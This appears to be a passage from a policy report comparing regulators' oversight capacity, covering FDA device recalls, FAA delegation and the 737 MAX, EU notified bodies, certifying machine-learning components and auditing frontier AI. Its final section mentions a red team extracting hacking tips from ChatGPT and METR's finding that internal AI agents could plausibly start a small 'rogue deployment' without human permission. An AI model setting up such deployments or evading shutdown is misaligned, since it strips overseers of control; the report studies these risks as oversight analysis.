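FDA officials told GAO that staff shortages often keep them from reading the progress reports or visiting customers. They prioritize class I recalls and the early stages of every recall, and they described closing recalls as on the "back burner". The timing data fit this account. Between 2020 and 2024, the FDA's average time to classify a class I recall fell from 45 business days to 32. But once the manufacturer had finished a class I recall, the FDA took another 263 business days on average to close it, which is more than a year.

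This is a sensible way to ration staff, since a late warning is usually more dangerous than a late closure. But the skipped checks matter, because recalls often miss some devices. In its earlier review, GAO examined 40 class I recalls that the FDA considered complete or had closed. In 21 of them, the company could not correct or remove every device.

The checks staff did make weren't always consistent. In one recall of an implanted pump, investigators made 68 checks with physicians. In 14 of them, the physician hadn't received the recall notice or didn't remember it. Investigators judged the recall ineffective in eight of these cases and effective in the other six. More staff would help the FDA do more checks, but the checks would also need a common standard.

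### Why 51% and 74% are only roughly comparable

| | Recalls begun 2005–2009 | Recalls begun in fiscal 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All recalls | 3,510 | 3,934 |
| Class I recalls | 131 | 350 |
| Closed late | 51% of 1,992 | 74% of 1,408 |
| Definition of late | More than 90 days | More than 90 business days |
| When the clock starts | The FDA agrees that the recall is complete | The manufacturer says that it is complete |

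Ninety business days is about 18 weeks, so the newer definition gives the FDA about five extra weeks. With the older time limit, the recent share would be at least 74%. The change in when the clock starts raises the recent share, because the delay now includes any time the FDA and a manufacturer spend settling whether a recall is complete. GAO hasn't recalculated both periods on the same basis, so the real deterioration could be larger or smaller than 23 percentage points.

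Both percentages also leave out recalls that were still open. In the recent data, only 93 of these were complete and waiting for the FDA to close them. Even if it closed all 93 on time, the late share would still be 69%. Another 2,433 were still under way, and the FDA could be faster or slower at closing those.

Total recalls rose by only 12% between the two periods, which is too little to explain much of the change. Class I recalls, which take the most work, nearly tripled. Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reports that the increase has continued, citing an FDA official's figure of 232% growth in class I recalls between 2020 and 2025.

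In late 2024 the FDA started hiring three more people to work on recalls and arranged for a contractor as a fourth. The federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the FDA also lost the contractor. The shortage predates the freeze, since the FDA was already hiring to fill it. Officials also told GAO that the agency's workforce plan for 2023 to 2027 was obsolete and that they had no new estimate of how many people they needed. In April 2026 the same official said that the FDA was still missing its closure goals but was hiring many people after the previous year's job cuts.

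These figures cover the FDA's oversight of recalls and don't directly measure how well it reviews software. Most recalls have causes other than software, and a device may have been safe for months before the FDA closes its recall. Still, officials said that time spent on recalls leaves less for other oversight, including routine inspections.

The recall data also show that the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to find problems. Manufacturers identified the fault in 96% of the recent recalls, and the FDA hasn't ordered a device recall since 1992.

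### Delegation in aviation

The FAA is short of inspectors too. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that a third of inspector posts were vacant at the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. The FAA sometimes inspects remotely when an inspector would normally need to be on site, and its risk models don't account for the extra uncertainty. Behm's evidence concerns airline maintenance. For new aircraft designs, the FAA supplements its staff by letting manufacturers' employees do much of its work.

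Under this system, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. The unit's engineers remain employees of the company. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself and is supposed to supervise the rest.

The best account of how this worked at Boeing is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA set up the team after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. JATR reported that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45. Of those, 24 were engineers, or about one for every 62 people in Boeing's unit. Six of the engineers were senior, and some of the others may have been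 new to the work.

These 24 engineers had to supervise Boeing's unit and also make the decisions that the FAA had kept for itself. The office had two technical staff for each of the five Boeing aircraft programmes it covered. JATR concluded that the shortage may have left too few FAA specialists involved in certifying the MAX.

### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall.

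The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. At first it kept the job of approving the safety documents for MCAS, but it later delegated that as well.

The FAA's engineers had little chance to notice how much MCAS had changed. Boeing didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version. It spread the description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Boeing kept the full hazard analysis, including its most important assumptions, in its internal files, and the FAA got a summary too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements didn't fully understand the system.

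### The assumptions behind the hazard assessment

Boeing classified one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", the second most serious category, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. To show that MCAS met the limit, the safety assessment multiplied the probability that the system would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be flying in a particular range of conditions at the time, which was put at 1 in 1,000. MCAS could therefore meet the limit with a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³).

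JATR called this a non-standard approach. In its view, the factor of 1 in 1,000 came from guidance for choosing which conditions to fly in handling tests. Without that factor, MCAS would have had to be a thousand times as reliable.

The assessment also depended on how fast pilots would react. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond, and Boeing assumed the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would have to correct twice as much movement. If the electric controls for the stabiliser weren't available by then, the pilot would have to turn a wheel by hand, which gets harder the further the stabiliser is out of position and the faster the aircraft is flying.

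JATR found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when pilots watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight may face several alarms at once.

In its own review, the FAA (2021) identified two more safety issues with the original design. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air. It could also reset and push the nose down repeatedly, so a pilot who reacted correctly the first time might have to keep doing so.

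None of these were coding errors, so neither a slower code inspection nor a proof that the code met its requirements would have caught them. Someone had to question the requirements by asking what would happen if the sensor was wrong and the pilots took longer than four seconds to respond. This work, called validation, takes people who understand the whole aircraft and how its pilots behave. According to JATR, the FAA had very few human factors experts on its certification staff.

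It's hard to say whether more FAA engineers would have prevented the crashes. JATR believed that the FAA's involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer. If the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would likely have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis might have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the pilots' main control for raising the nose.

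This judgement is made with hindsight. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process and still misunderstood MCAS. A larger staff might have followed the same process and reached the same result.

### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It also has to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. These rules address what went wrong on the MAX, but they also give the FAA's engineers more work.

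The FAA also needs independence to check such assumptions properly. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.

DOT OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft partly under old standards. The 737 first passed certification in 1967, and parts of the MAX had to meet only the standards of that time. JATR found that the rule worked well for separate changes, but didn't adequately cover how they added up or affected the rest of the aircraft. The rule saves the manufacturer and the regulator work by focusing on what has changed, which can leave interactions with older parts unexamined.

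The other change was to the final safety check on each finished aircraft. The FAA took over this check for all 737 MAXs in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing did the checks in alternating weeks. The two sides reported similar findings, so the FAA gave the job back to Boeing for both models in July 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

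That was a good way to test delegation, and other regulators could copy it. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results and may have been more careful than usual. And these checks establish whether a finished aircraft is fit to fly, not whether the assumptions behind its design were right, so the result doesn't show that Boeing could be trusted to assess a system like MCAS.

### Paid assessors in Europe

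In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices usually pay an outside assessor, called a "notified body", to assess the device and issue a certificate. Most notified bodies are private companies, and national authorities designate and supervise them. In principle, their capacity can grow with demand, because more applications bring in more fees.

The EU's capacity to certify medical devices didn't grow fast enough when it introduced stricter rules in 2021. Notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, had to qualify again under the new rules, and fewer than 40 had done so by the start of 2023. European Commission figures from late 2022 show about 8,000 applications and about 2,000 certificates issued. Certification often took more than a year. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, so the EU extended the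 deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

Many manufacturers caused some of the delay themselves by applying late or sending incomplete files. These numbers come from an unusually difficult transition, so they can't show how the system performs in normal years. But they show that funding assessment through fees doesn't quickly increase the number of trained assessors. When demand jumped, the EU gave manufacturers more time and left older certificates in force for longer.

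### Capacity and independence

There is a good case for delegation. Most aviation authorities use it, and JATR didn't think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed properly involved. A manufacturer's engineers know the design better than a visiting inspector does. Replacing Boeing's unit with government staff would have required an FAA office more than 30 times as large, and many of the recruits would probably have had to come from Boeing. Delegation also lets a regulator concentrate its own experts on new or dangerous features.

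The main objection is that checkers depend on the company they check. JATR found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on engineers acting for the FAA. These engineers had to try to resolve problems within Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts, and they had to send the unit a summary of any conversation in which they asked the FAA a technical question. DOT OIG concluded that the structure didn't make them independent enough. A notified body is separate from the manufacturer but can still lose a customer by being strict. Outside evaluators of AI systems can face a similar conflict if they rely on developers for money or access.

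Some safeguards cost little. A regulator could choose the assessor while the company pays, repeat a random sample of decisions, or give delegated engineers a direct line to its own staff. But the regulator still needs enough experts to recognise which decisions it should make itself. The FAA could have kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but delegated it without understanding how MCAS had changed.

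## Learned components in aircraft, cars and medical devices

Programmers write down what conventional software does, so a reviewer can read it and a proof tool can check it against a specification. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data instead. Engineers mostly use learned components for tasks that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

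### Where the chain breaks

Suppose an airliner has a camera system that finds the runway during the approach. If programmers wrote its software by hand, the avionics rules would require them to break "find the runway" into smaller requirements, such as detecting two long edges that converge, until each was simple enough to code. Every line of code would trace back to a requirement, and every requirement would have tests.

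When a system uses a trained network, engineers can still require it to find the runway from 3 km away in daylight, but they can't trace that requirement to lower levels of the design. They choose a network design and collect thousands of labelled images. A training algorithm then adjusts up to millions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's answers match the labels, and nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter serves.

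The code that runs the network is short. In a common design, it multiplies inputs by parameters, adds up the results, replaces any negative total with zero, and repeats this many times. A single image will normally run every statement and take both branches of the step that replaces negative totals, which gives full statement and branch coverage. Since that step depends on only one condition, the image also gives full MC/DC coverage, the strictest coverage measure for level A avionics. A network trained on wrong labels would get the same coverage, because it runs the same code with different parameters.

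Testers could instead count how many of the network's neurons the tests switch on and off. But 1,000 neurons have up to 2^1000 on-off combinations, and no requirement specifies which combinations matter.

The requirement is also hard to make exact, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers have to set an acceptable error rate and measure it. By the 3/r rule, showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians takes about 30,000 test images without a miss. The images have to be independent and representative of real traffic, so 30,000 video frames of the same few people would not be enough.

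### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA focuses on whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and whether the trained model works on data it hasn't seen and in all foreseeable conditions.

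This can take a lot of data. If a runway detector has to handle five kinds of light, six kinds of weather, ten types of runway and four approach angles, there are 1,200 combinations. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take 3,000 images of each, or 3.6 million in total. Developers could test fewer combinations if they had evidence that some conditions don't affect each other.

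EASA's 2024 guidance keeps learned components away from the most critical functions. For supervised learning, where the training data have labels, EASA will at first accept only components at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA cites limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives.

A runway detector whose failure could crash the aircraft would therefore not qualify, but the same detector might qualify as a cross-check for pilots who already had other guidance, if a failure only made their work harder. The limit depends on how the aircraft uses the network's output, so a company can use the technology early by limiting it to a less critical function.

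EASA is still turning this guidance into rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and a draft of its next concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), covering reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. In September, an EASA conference paper (EASA, 2026) still described that version as proposed. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft would lower the required level by one step for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

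The US has not gone as far. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The FAA's roadmap gives no dates, whereas EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its own roadmap (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

The FAA distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. It warns that systems that keep learning could drift from the behaviour that made them safe, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Developers can retrain a fixed system and install the new version, but Unmanned Airspace quotes the FAA as saying that the need to assure each update limits how often they can do this. In-service data could reveal a weakness within days, but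 gathering evidence that a fix is safe could take much longer.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers American research that ended in September 2024. It concludes that safety-critical systems can't use AI safely without significant advances in certification.

### Cars and medical devices

The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, but a pedestrian detector can miss someone in a dark coat even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, added guidance on AI, including how to manage training data.

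US carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval before selling them. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigates problems afterwards. US car rules have no equivalent of EASA's limit at level C, so robotaxis already rely on trained networks for tasks where a mistake could kill someone. States can add conditions, and California requires permits for driverless cars.

The FDA reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counts 878 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by March 2024, all in class II, the middle category of risk. It cites an earlier survey in which 82% of AI devices were for radiology or cardiology, where a doctor usually sees the result before acting on it. The FDA has no general ban on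 AI in the highest class, but it reviews those devices more stringently.

Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and the FDA reviews that plan instead of each update. For example, a company might get permission to retrain a tumour detector for new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a test set.

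This could save a lot of reviewing time, but the test has to stay trustworthy over many updates. If a version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95^20). Using fresh test data for each attempt would not remove this problem, so the plan would have to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark.

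### Recalls of AI devices

Chen and colleagues compared the causes of recalls for AI devices, software-related devices and all other devices. All three groups had reached the market through the FDA's usual route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is equivalent to an existing one.

| | All devices except AI | Software-related devices | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 43,100 | 9,639 | 162 |
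| Any software cause | 9% | 39% | 46% |
| Software design alone | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| A change to the product or process | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Cause still under investigation | 9% | 6% | 23% |

Software faults account for a larger share of recalls among AI devices than among software-related devices. The gap may be wider than it looks, because manufacturers were still investigating almost a quarter of the AI recalls. Excluding recalls under investigation, the share is 60% for AI devices and 41% for software-related devices.

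But these are shares of causes, so they don't show how often AI devices fail. AI devices had fewer recalls per 100 devices than the rest (18 against 26), but that comparison is just as weak, because many AI devices are new and there has been less time to find their faults.

The figures also can't show whether the learned component caused a recall. The FDA's categories of recall causes include software design, labelling and faulty materials, but not poor training data or a model that fails on new patients. A scanner with an AI feature counts as an AI device even if the company recalled it for a loose part. The study didn't record how manufacturers had tested each device, so it can't show whether more testing on patients would have prevented recalls.

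Chen and colleagues argue that changes cause a larger share of recalls for AI devices than for other groups, and they recommend thorough verification after every change. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a difference is weak because it rests on only 11 recalls. With three fewer, the share would be 5%, the same as for the other groups.

### Waymo's recalls and freeway pauses

Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the company has had to recall their software repeatedly because it handled specific situations badly.

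| Reported to NHTSA | What the cars could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stop for a school bus, then drive on while its lights were still flashing | Software update, now under investigation |
| May 2026 | Slow down, then drive into standing water | Operational changes from 20 April |
| June 2026 | Enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed | Software update from 16 June |
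| November 2026 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | Still in development in late November |
| November 2026 | Fail to stay stopped for a police officer directing traffic | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The flooding recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The freeway incidents began around the same time. CBT News reports one in Phoenix on 11 April and eight more there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between traffic cones into construction areas in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then restricted freeway driving for the first time.

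The June update evidently didn't solve the whole problem. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo told reporters the new recall concerned unusual circumstances and that nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The two November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

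The school bus problem has followed a similar course. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's update failed to fix it, because most of the violations under review happened after the company installed the update.

When programmers fix an ordinary bug, they can rerun the test that failed and read the changed lines to see what else they affect. Waymo can replay the recorded construction zones, but the next road crew may arrange its cones differently, so a fix can pass every known case and leave the hazard in place.

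Trained networks should not be blamed for all of this. CBT News reports that in the June recall, some cars failed to recognise the closure and others prioritised avoiding another hazard. The first cause sounds like a failure of perception, which is normally handled by a network, but the second could come from a badly chosen rule. The police recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, so the fault may have been in how the software retained the signal.

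Keeping the cars off freeways is a crude remedy, but it is much easier to verify than a better detector, because a conventional program can check each planned route against a map and reject any that includes a freeway.

### What a proof about a neural network establishes

Proof tools can also check networks, using the same idea of tracking ranges of values as the static analysers described earlier. Suppose a toy detector looks at two pixels, `x1` and `x2`, with brightness from 0 to 1, and reports a pedestrian if its score is above zero:

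```
a = max(0, x1 - x2)
b = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
score = a - 2*b
```

In one photograph, `x1` is 0.7 and `x2` is 0.2, so the score is 0.5 and the detector reports a pedestrian. An engineer wants to prove that the detector would still report one if each pixel changed by up to 0.15. Then `x1` lies between 0.55 and 0.85 and `x2` between 0.05 and 0.35, so `a` lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and `b` between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the tool can't yet rule out a missed pedestrian.

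But `a` can't be at its lowest when `b` is at its highest, because they depend on the same pixels. The tool therefore splits the problem in two:

- If `b` is zero, the score is `x1 - x2`, which is at least 0.2.
- If `b` is above zero, the score works out as `2 - x1 - 3*x2`, which is at least 2 − 0.85 − 1.05 = 0.1.

The score is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce a billion cases. Good tools avoid most of this splitting into cases by calculating tighter ranges first.

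The result covers every small change to the pixels of one photograph. Each new photograph needs its own proof, and a pedestrian stepping behind a parked car changes the image by far more than 0.15 per pixel. Most proofs about image networks are of this type because robustness to small pixel changes is one of the few properties engineers can state exactly in pixels.

Networks with a few physical inputs allow more useful specifications. ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system, takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Engineers can specify what it should advise over whole ranges of distance and speed, and check whether it does so for every input in those ranges.

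Researchers have tried to get the same benefit for cameras. In one test problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. With the two networks connected, a tool can check the steering for a whole range of positions. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it wouldn't cover puddles if the generator never produces an image with one.

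### How large the networks are

These examples come from an annual competition between proof tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It had 13 tools in 2026, up from 8 teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

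That percentage depends on the choice of problems, which the participants propose and vote on. A test on six image classifiers is a better guide to the difficulty. Researchers had trained these networks to be easy to verify, but when they ran the winning tool on 60,000 problems with them, it left 5% unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the problems for one network.

Training a network this way can also make it less accurate. One version classified 84% of small test photographs correctly, and the tool could prove that 66% would keep their correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Accuracy this low would make a pedestrian detector useless, even with the proofs.

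The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier that was already in the 2022 competition, so the maximum size hasn't grown in four years. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had 175 billion parameters in 2020, almost 1,300 times as many as that classifier. The leading developers now rarely publish the sizes of their models.

The gap is even larger for transformers, the type of network used in language models. Two small image transformers in the competition had about 70,000 parameters each and classified only about 60% of their test images correctly. A network for classifying sentences had about 4,000 parameters. Even if the tools could handle a frontier model, someone would still have to write a specification, and "don't help anyone build a weapon" is much harder to define than a range of pixel values.

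AI may speed up work on the tools. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude write Vibecheck over two months. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect results, while an established tool in fourth place had 94 incorrect results.

Those errors matter because most of these tools, unlike Isabelle in the seL4 kernel proof, don't produce a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers detect a false proof mainly when another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Rounding also causes errors. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

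### Monitors with a simple fallback

Designers can also avoid proving anything about the network. They let it control the system while a much simpler program, called a run-time monitor, checks for danger and switches control to an equally simple backup if it detects any. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres a second, and the pavement ends 11 metres from the centre line. The backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, so the aircraft travels 5 metres before braking starts and 25 metres while braking. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centre line, it moves about 5.2 metres sideways over those 30 metres, so the monitor must take over before the aircraft is 5.8 metres off centre. This rule takes only a few lines of code. It holds no matter what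 the network does, and a proof tool could check it for every speed and heading.

Backing up a complex system with a separate one is an old idea. The Space Shuttle carried separate backup software, and the Sizewell B reactor has a simple hard-wired system behind its complex one. The backup for a learned component also has to be independent. If the monitor estimated position from the same camera as the neural network, glare could mislead both. Without partitioning, a fault in the network's software could disable the monitor.

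Pedestrian detection is a harder case, because a simple program can't tell when the network has missed someone. A radar backup could stop the car for any large object ahead, but it would also brake for harmless objects. If engineers made it less sensitive to prevent this, it would miss some people. The backup also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a taxiing aircraft, but it is impossible in flight and creates a new hazard when a car does it in a fast freeway lane.

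Certification rules may also limit how much a monitor helps. In conventional avionics, a designer can sometimes justify a lower criticality level for a component if another, independent component protects against its failure. EASA's 2024 guidance rules out such reductions inside AI components for now. On a strict reading, a network steering a level A system would stay at level A even with a fully proved monitor beside it, and EASA wouldn't accept the network.

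## How much auditing frontier AI systems get

Proof tools can't handle models as large as those behind Claude or ChatGPT, and no simple monitor can recognise every dangerous answer a chatbot might give. Auditors of frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers, mostly have to rely on testing, the developer's records and their own judgement. They also have to finish before a newer model makes their findings out of date.

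### How quickly the work arrives

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November, less than four months after that cutoff. OpenAI has moved at a similar pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and by September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra.

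The models also change a lot between versions. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every five or six months. A model trained with twice the computing power may have abilities that nobody thought to test for in the previous model, though it doesn't need twice as much auditing.

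METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would take on tasks the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. A METR researcher also warned in the same piece that people overstate the precision of these measurements. Longer time horizons make testing more expensive, because testers have to write longer tasks and pay experts to attempt them for comparison.

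Developers may also be speeding up. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

### How tests wear out

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its hardest tier was meant to stay difficult for years. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

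Saturation matters because many safety arguments depend on what a model can't do. If a model fails nearly every task in a test of hacking skill, that is some evidence that it couldn't carry out a serious attack. But if it passes nearly all of them, the limit of its skill is still unknown, and the auditor needs a harder test to find it.

Tests can also become less useful when their answers become public. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 tasks in one METR collection, about 34%, have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. METR used 97 tasks from the collection in its time horizon benchmark. It isn't clear how many of those 97 have public solutions, so the share could be anything from zero to two-thirds.

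Even a fresh test can understate a model's abilities if the tester limits computing power, because models often do better when they can work for longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An auditor with a small budget may therefore reach a more reassuring conclusion than one with a large budget.

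### Who does the checking

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best-funded government auditor. It reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. At 1,800 hours each, 100 people work 180,000 hours a year, almost as many as FAA staff spent on the Boeing 787 in eight years. But the institute's staff divide their time among several companies' models, research and advising the government.

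The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Showing that safeguards hold takes far longer than showing that they can fail, because the next attack might always work.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is much smaller. ProPublica's copy of its tax filing for 2024 lists revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. METR has hired more researchers since then. Beth Barnes, who founded the organization, calls recruiting the central constraint on its work and says fundraising limits recruiting because AI companies pay so much.

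METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using a significant amount of free access to their models. It depends on these companies less than Europe's notified bodies depend on their customers, who pay them directly. METR still needs the companies' permission to see anything that isn't public.

Anthropic has recently let METR see much more. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that Anthropic can't veto what the six publish about risk.

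Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every frontier developer do this, and compared it to having bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR employees also have close social ties to AI companies' staff, which might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

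A bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR can only publish its findings or walk away. METR is only partly independent, but its staff don't work for the company they examine, unlike the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. Six people can investigate a few important claims, but they can't check everything a company with thousands of employees does.

### How far reviews lag behind the models

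METR's recent work shows how old the evidence can be by the time the public sees a conclusion. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment (the risk that models act against their developers' or users' intentions) and on AI that automates research and development.

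| What METR assessed | Date of the latest evidence or models covered | METR published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agents at four companies | 16 March 2026 | 19 May | 64 days |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment | 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 97 days |
| Anthropic's case on automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days |

If time horizons still double every three and a half months, they can double between the date a review covers and the date it appears. Part of this delay is Anthropic's, because it needed time to write its own report first.

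Closer access can shorten the delay. On 5 November METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the previous month. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions that mattered. Readers get the auditors' conclusions much sooner but have to take more of them on trust.

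### What the audits could conclude

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticising the company's evidence for it. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

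METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only after supplying part of the argument that the developer should have made, using other evidence that included its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked whether AI agents inside the four companies could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

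The October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment was less extensive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, without the access that METR has since gained. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

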